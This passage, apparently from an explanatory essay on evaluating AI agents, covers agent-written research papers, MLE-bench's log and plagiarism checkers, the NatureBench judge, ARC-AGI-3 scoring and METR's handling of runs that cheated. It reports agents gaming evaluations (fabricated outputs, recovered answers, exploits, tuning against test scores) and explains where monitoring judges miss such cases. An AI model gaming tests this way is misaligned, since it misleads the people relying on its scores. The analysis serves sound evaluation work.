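The agents handled the engineering almost entirely without help. They surveyed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. The researchers had to fix only one technical fault, a bug in the harness. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions had expected the agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve. The reviewers still rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

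The agents' research judgement was much weaker than their engineering. Both began with ambitious ideas similar to the original authors', then dropped them after small, unconvincing tests. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents requested reviews from AI tools throughout. These reviews repeatedly rated the drafts inadequate, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. More money would not have helped them, and without a scoring function they had no simple way to turn extra attempts into a better paper.

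On Kaggle, by contrast, Claude Code running on the same Opus 4.8 won medals in most of the contests in Li and colleagues' comparison. An employer might well hire a person with that record to lead a research project, but the two rejected papers are a good reason not to infer that an agent with the same record could lead one.

These results do not show that contest success and research ability are less closely linked in agents than in people. Nobody gave a Kaggle Grandmaster six days to work on these questions. Many Grandmasters would probably have failed too, because the original authors had worked on their questions for months and choosing what to study is a different task from winning a contest. A proper test would give contests and research questions to a range of people and agents, then compare how well contest results predict research results in each group.

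The study is also limited to the two papers Kirgis and colleagues chose, and its findings might not apply to more routine research that takes less creativity. The reviewers were co-authors of the study, had their own preferred answers to the questions, and knew that an AI system had written the papers. Bias could have lowered the scores somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain the rejections. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have disqualified them, and the AI reviewing tools raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers.

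The cause of the failures is less clear. In the paper on tabular data, the agent tried a few statistics without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. The human reviewer called this a "huge leap". In its own final review, the agent had already objected that six failed statistics did not show that the signal was absent. The model could evidently recognise the mistake, but the agent didn't go back and do the missing work. In Firestone's terms, this could be a superficial failure that a better harness would fix, for example by making the agent start again after several rejections, or it could be a deeper weakness in judgement. The study's co-authors disagree about how to interpret it. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness, nearly all the failures recurred, so the original harness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

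## Would grading how the task was solved make the comparison better?

Process grading can catch leaks and shortcuts that a final score hides. For example, a grader who can see how an agent reached its result can tell a trained model from a copied answer file. Evaluators review logs and code, count actions, set rules for runs that cheated, or mark written reasoning. These methods also introduce errors and choices, some of which can change which agent comes first.

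### Reading the logs and the code

MLE-bench's log checker is a language model that reads an agent's logs and checks whether the agent wrote its predictions by hand instead of training a model, called another language model for help, or tried to get data, code or other resources without permission. Chan and colleagues ran it on all the medal-winning submissions in their original experiments. They give the checker's model as GPT-4o in the main text but GPT-4o mini in the appendix.

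All of its flags were false positives. It flagged 14.1% of o1-preview's medal-winning submissions (about 29 of roughly 200) as hand-written, and human reviewers cleared them all. For Llama 3.1 405B, it wrongly flagged 11.8% for seeking unauthorised resources. For GPT-4o in the AIDE harness, it wrongly flagged only 0.6%, all as hand-written.

Nobody knows how often the checker misses a real violation, because people reviewed only the runs it had flagged. Measuring that would require planting known violations in the logs and counting how many it finds. Even a checker that rarely misses violations can be unusable on its own if cheating is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 medal-winning runs involved cheating, and the checker catches nine of them but also flags 14.1% of the legitimate runs. It would flag about 149 runs, of which 140 were legitimate. A newer model would presumably make fewer mistakes,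 but leaderboard organizers would need to know how many before disqualifying entries based only on its flags.

The plagiarism check uses a program called Dolos to compare an agent's code with the top 50 notebooks from the same Kaggle contest. Dolos first replaces the code with generic tokens, so that renaming variables doesn't hide copying. It then takes fingerprints of sequences of 23 tokens and computes the share that two files have in common. Chan and colleagues disqualify a submission if the similarity exceeds 60% and send it to a person for review. None of the medal-winning submissions exceeded the threshold.

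This is decent evidence that the agents didn't paste in whole notebooks, but only weak evidence that they didn't borrow ideas, because an agent can rebuild a winner's design in new code that shares hardly any fingerprints with the original. The check would miss the six design choices that Cobra Agent shared with the human winner of AI4Code unless the code also matched. It would also miss a solution from outside the 50 notebooks, or one that its author described only in a discussion post.

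Reading a model's reasoning sometimes reveals something that nobody had thought to test for and that the score alone could not show. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, gives an example in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In the older ARC-AGI puzzles, people see coloured grids and models receive grids of numbers. While verifying a score for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the foundation noticed that the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the right colours, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the benchmark. The foundation concluded that the model had probably seen a lot of ARC-AGI data in training.

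### A judge that can decide first place

In *NatureBench*, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviews every run for fabricated outputs, hand-written rules in place of learning, recovered answers, gaming of the feedback, and other ways of avoiding training. A run that it flags gets no score.

The published completion rates imply that the judge rejected 34 of the 1,062 runs that had produced a score. Thirteen of the 34 were by GPT-5.5, and none were by either Claude Opus model. Without the judge, some of the 13 would presumably have counted as matching the published result, since a shortcut is meant to get a good score.

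The verdicts could therefore have determined the winner. Claude Opus 4.7 matched the published result on 43 of the 90 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 40. If four of the 13 rejections were wrong, and those four runs had matched the published result, GPT-5.5 would have come first. *NatureBench* gives no error rate for the judge. The judge and the winning model both come from Anthropic, which is a good reason to have people recheck the 13 rejections and a sample of the runs that passed, though it isn't evidence of bias.

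The benchmark's team reviewed part of the process by auditing every task with an extreme score, and found no faulty task. They traced the very low scores to the relative gap, which magnifies shortfalls. Some very high scores probably came from agents that optimised only the scored metric, while the original researchers had been balancing several. The team also checked the tasks most exposed to leaks and gaming, and reports that the judge caught the rare genuine exploit.

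But a judge can only enforce the rules it has. In one task on predicting the function of DNA sequences, GPT-5.5 made 258 submissions and received an exact test score for each. It tuned its decision thresholds as it went and got its best result on attempt 220. The judge accepted the run because trained models had produced all the predictions. MLE-bench's maintainers moved LoongFlow to a separate table because it had used test scores to guide its search. *NatureBench* allows every agent to do this, so GPT-5.5's run broke no rule, but its score (14% below the published result) may still overstate the agent's ability.

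Reviewing trial runs before the contest may be even more useful than reviewing runs afterwards. The team first ran Claude Opus 4.6 on all the candidate tasks and read its working as well as its scores, which exposed leaked answers and faulty graders. They then gave two models the original papers and asked them to reproduce the methods. After that, human reviewers dropped 45 tasks and repaired 17. A similar review of MLE-bench might have revealed the kidney and smartphone leaks before anyone published a medal rate.

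The main drawback is reading time. Claude Opus 4.7 attempted 90 tasks and wrote an average of about 179,000 tokens on each, roughly the length of a long novel. People can't read all of that for twelve models, so a language model does the first reading, and its error rate matters a lot.

### Counting actions

Counting an agent's actions is a way to grade how it solved a task without a judge. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games in which an agent earns points for finishing with few moves. Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so every player has to spend some moves working them out.

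If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the agent took to complete it, the agent's score for the level is

(h / a)²

An agent that needs as many actions as the baseline gets 100%, and one that needs twice as many gets 25%. If the baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 100, it gets 1%. An unfinished level scores 0. The foundation's paper caps a level at 115%, so that one unusually short solution can't lift the whole average. (The printed formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%.)

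The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on, because the early levels are meant to be easy. Here is an invented agent in a game with five levels.

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
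| 4 | 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | not completed | 0 | 0 |

The agent gets 5.59 / 15, or 37.3%. Another rule caps a game's score at the weighted share of levels completed, here 10 / 15 or 66.7%, which doesn't affect this result. An outcome-only grader would have reported that the agent completed four of five levels.

The human side of this comparison is much better documented than Kaggle's. The foundation had ten members of the public try each game at a testing centre in San Francisco and counted their actions. That makes at least 1,350 attempts across the benchmark's 135 games, not counting the games it rejected. No one can make a similar count for an old Kaggle contest, because the stored leaderboard doesn't record how many experiments each team ran.

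The comparison still depends on which people are included. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among those who completed it (the higher of the middle two if their number is even), so people who gave up don't affect it. The foundation considered a game for the benchmark if at least two of the ten people finished it. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that someone solved each game, and a typical person who tried them all might score well below 100%. An agent that scores 100% has matched people who succeeded, which is harder than beating a median that includes people who barely tried.

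The foundation chose actions over time or computing power partly because a count of actions penalises brute force. It does penalise brute force within the game, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the count excludes reasoning time and computation outside the game. Once an agent has worked out the rules, it can write its own simulation, try thousands of plans there and play only the best. People can plan ahead too, but they can't try thousands of plans.

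Action counts also don't reveal exploits. The foundation imagines an agent that exploits a fault to complete a level in two actions when people take 20. The agent would get the maximum score for that level. The cap limits how much this would raise the average, but an outsider looking at the count would think the agent had just played very efficiently.

### One model, two harnesses

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on the same set of games. ARC Prize reports both in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

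| Harness | What the model keeps between moves | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | notes that it chooses to carry forward | 62.7% | about $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | its earlier reasoning, with long histories condensed | 99.9% | about $19,000 |

With the standard harness, the model has to write down whatever it will need later and work out the rest again. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's reasoning and, when the history gets long, replaces the history with a shorter version (a step called compaction). In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued for these two features. It showed a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with both settings on.

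Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. According to *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none. That is 34 points above its score in the standard harness at maximum effort. In cases both harnesses solved, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

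Both scores are defensible. The standard harness treats models from different companies alike, so it is better for ranking them. The adapter is closer to how a person plays, since people remember why they made their last move. Its two features also aren't specific to these games, unlike the hand-crafted strategies in earlier harnesses. In the foundation's tests, one of those harnesses raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% in another.

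So an efficiency score depends on the harness at least as much as a medal rate does. The adapter also makes it harder to review how the agent played, because outsiders cannot read the reasoning carried between moves. ARC Prize could still describe some of Astra's behaviour, such as writing down a game's mechanics as logical rules and inventing shorthand to track them. Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels.

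The score doesn't include cost, though the foundation plots cost next to the score on its leaderboard. If each run covered the 55 games in the test set once, the standard harness cost about $470 per game and the adapter about $340. A person can finish one of these games in about 20 minutes. Someone could reasonably say that Astra learns a new game more efficiently than people do but costs far more per finished game.

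### What to do with a run that cheated

A reviewer who finds that an agent cheated still has to decide how to count the run. METR faced this problem in June 2026, when it estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent with a time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, and more of the shorter ones.

| How METR treated runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
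|---|---|
| as failures | 11.3 hours |
| discarded | about 71 hours |
| as successes | over 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, though both come from the same set of runs. The estimate depends on how cheating is counted. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at very long tasks, succeeding honestly in three, failing honestly in three and cheating in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% (three out of six) if those runs are discarded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%. Counting cheating as failure therefore puts the horizon at shorter tasks than these, discarding the runs puts it at the length of these tasks, and counting cheating as success puts it at longer ones.

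Discarding the runs assumes that the agent would have done about as well on those tasks as on the others. Agents probably cheat more when an honest attempt isn't working, so discarding likely removes many tasks they would have failed and overestimates their ability. Counting cheating as failure underestimates it if the agent could have solved some of the tasks honestly. The true value is likely to lie between the first two estimates. METR cautioned that the June figures were not robust, and it had said in May that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The two larger numbers therefore mainly show how much the result depends on how cheating is scored.

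The same choice swaps the top two models in *NatureBench*. If rejected and missing runs count as −1, Claude Opus 4.7 has the best median gap (−0.007) and GPT-5.5 is second (−0.055). If only accepted runs count, GPT-5.5 is first (+0.001). Dropping the 13 rejected runs helped GPT-5.5, the model with the most rejections.

Counting cheating as failure is the most sensible default for a comparison with a human leaderboard. A disqualified contestant gets no medal, but the contest stays on their record. Publishing all three figures, as METR does, is better still, because readers can see how much of the result depends on the rule.

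### Marking a written proof

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, examiners have always graded the reasoning. Students write full proofs for six problems, and the examiners award up to seven points for each. An incomplete proof with the right idea can earn some of the points. A correct answer without a proof earns little, so guessing or remembering only the answer helps much less than it would in a contest that checks only answers.

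The NVIDIA-based system's 30 points in 2026 came from the same marking. Its own checking software had scored its proofs too high, by more than the one-point margin for gold, so self-marking could easily have given gold to an entry that missed it. The independent panel that marked the late proof of the last problem is less authoritative than the official graders but more authoritative than the system itself.

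Official marking makes the 30 points easier to compare with a student's score than most AI evaluation results are. The graders were experts who worked for the contest rather than the developer, and they marked students' proofs too. But official marking takes a lot of expert time, so it would be hard to repeat for dozens of models every month.

A proof shows why a statement is true, but it doesn't have to show how the author found it. If a system writes a thousand proofs and submits the best, an examiner sees one good proof, just as a Kaggle grader sees one good file. Marking proofs therefore grades the process only in a limited sense. It rules out correct answers backed by wrong reasoning, but it doesn't reveal the number of attempts, the computing power or any use of remembered material. Using new problems and an official run deals with some of that.

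Written reasoning also helps only if the grader can follow it. An unfamiliar proof takes longer to mark than a clear, standard one and gives the examiner more chances to miss a gap or see one that isn't there. Most contests have nothing like a proof to mark. The predictions in the iceberg contest, for example, don't come with reasons, and an explanation that an agent wrote afterwards might not describe what its model does.

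### When the better method loses marks

Any rule about how to solve a task can exclude a good solution. MLE-bench forbids agents from writing predictions from their own knowledge, because they might be recalling the answers from training. But in the contest on insulting comments, a language model can read each comment and judge whether it is an insult. That could well work better than any classifier the agent trains, and a website that wanted to filter insults would be happy to use it. Chan and colleagues have a good reason for the rule, since their test set is public and the predictions alone don't show whether the model judged the comments or recalled the answers, but the rule excludes legitimate judgments along with recalled answers.

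*NatureBench* has a similar problem with hand-written rules. Its judge treats replacing learning with rules as a shortcut, which it often will be. But in science, a short rule that predicts as well as a large trained model may be the more valuable discovery.

Giving marks for resembling the human solution would be worse. In an analysis of 900 runs from the benchmark, agents matched the published result in 37.7% of cases when they used the same broad kind of method as the original paper, and in 29.6% when they used a different kind. A grader who required the original kind of method would have rejected all the successes in the second group. The same grader would also reject a fair but unfamiliar method such as ALE-Agent's annealing.

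Efficiency scores have a milder version of this problem. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent that spends ten extra moves confirming a rule scores lower than one that guesses the rule correctly. Outside a game, the first agent may be more trustworthy, especially when mistakes have serious consequences. The low weight of the first level leaves some room for exploration, but squaring the ratio penalises exploration heavily in later levels.

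These objections apply more to some uses of process evidence than to others. Checking whether an agent read an answer file is fairly safe, because reading it has no value to anyone once the contest is over. Scoring the quality or elegance of the agent's approach is much riskier. Process evidence works best for deciding whether a result is valid and how to describe it, while the contest's own scoring function still measures how good the result is.

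### Reporting more than one number

A developer can publish the process next to the result instead of grading it. Chan and colleagues encourage developers to state the model and harness, whether the agent had internet access, the hardware, the running time, and any Kaggle solutions in the agent's prompts. MLE-bench's leaderboard already lists the model and running time. The auditor who proposed extra columns for it in March 2026 also filled them in for the existing entries.

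| Agent | Medal rate | Hours | Graphics processors | Outside knowledge | Test scores used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIBuildAI | 63.1% | 24 | one A100 | not verifiable | not verifiable |
| CAIR MARS+ | 62.7% | 24 | two H100 | yes | no |
| MLEvolve | 61.3% | 12 | one H200 | yes | no |
| PiEvolve | 61.3% | 24 | one H100 | no | no |
| PiEvolve, shorter run | 52.0% | 12 | one H100 | no | no |

"Outside knowledge" covers searching the web during the run and consulting a prepared collection of advice. MLEvolve and PiEvolve tie on medal rate alone. With the extra columns, MLEvolve looks faster, since it reached 61.3% in 12 hours and PiEvolve reached 52.0%. But PiEvolve ran on an older processor and without the outside knowledge that MLEvolve had. A company with its own unusual data might prefer PiEvolve, because advice about Kaggle contests may not help there.

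The "not verifiable" entries are also useful because they show that nobody could check. The columns still depend on honest developers or on someone willing to read their code. The auditor's own "no" for PiEvolve, for example, rests only on its developers' paper.

A result on a single contest can be treated the same way. A full entry for an invented agent in the pizza contest might look like this.

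| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Raw score | AUC of 0.78; guessing gives 0.5, the median team had 0.60 |
| Place | silver medal, ahead of at least 89% of 462 teams |
| Test data | 1,162 requests taken from the public training data, not the ones the human teams were tested on |
| Conditions | one attempt, 24 hours, one graphics processor, no web access, no test scores during the run |
| Known leaks | the files name whoever gave the pizza; the agent's code doesn't use that field |
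| Review | a language model read the full log, and a person checked the code |

The medal alone would make this agent look worse than one that used the leak and won gold. The raw score shows the agent did far better than the median team, and the line on test data is a reminder that its leaderboard place is an estimate.

People can easily leave out extra columns when they quote a result. ARC Prize published Astra's two scores with the harness beside each. The comparison that spread was 99.9% for Astra with the Provider Adapter against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol with the standard harness. TNW admits that its launch coverage made the same comparison without mentioning the difference in harness. Developers could make this less likely by putting the most important condition in the same sentence as the score, as in "62.7% with the standard harness".
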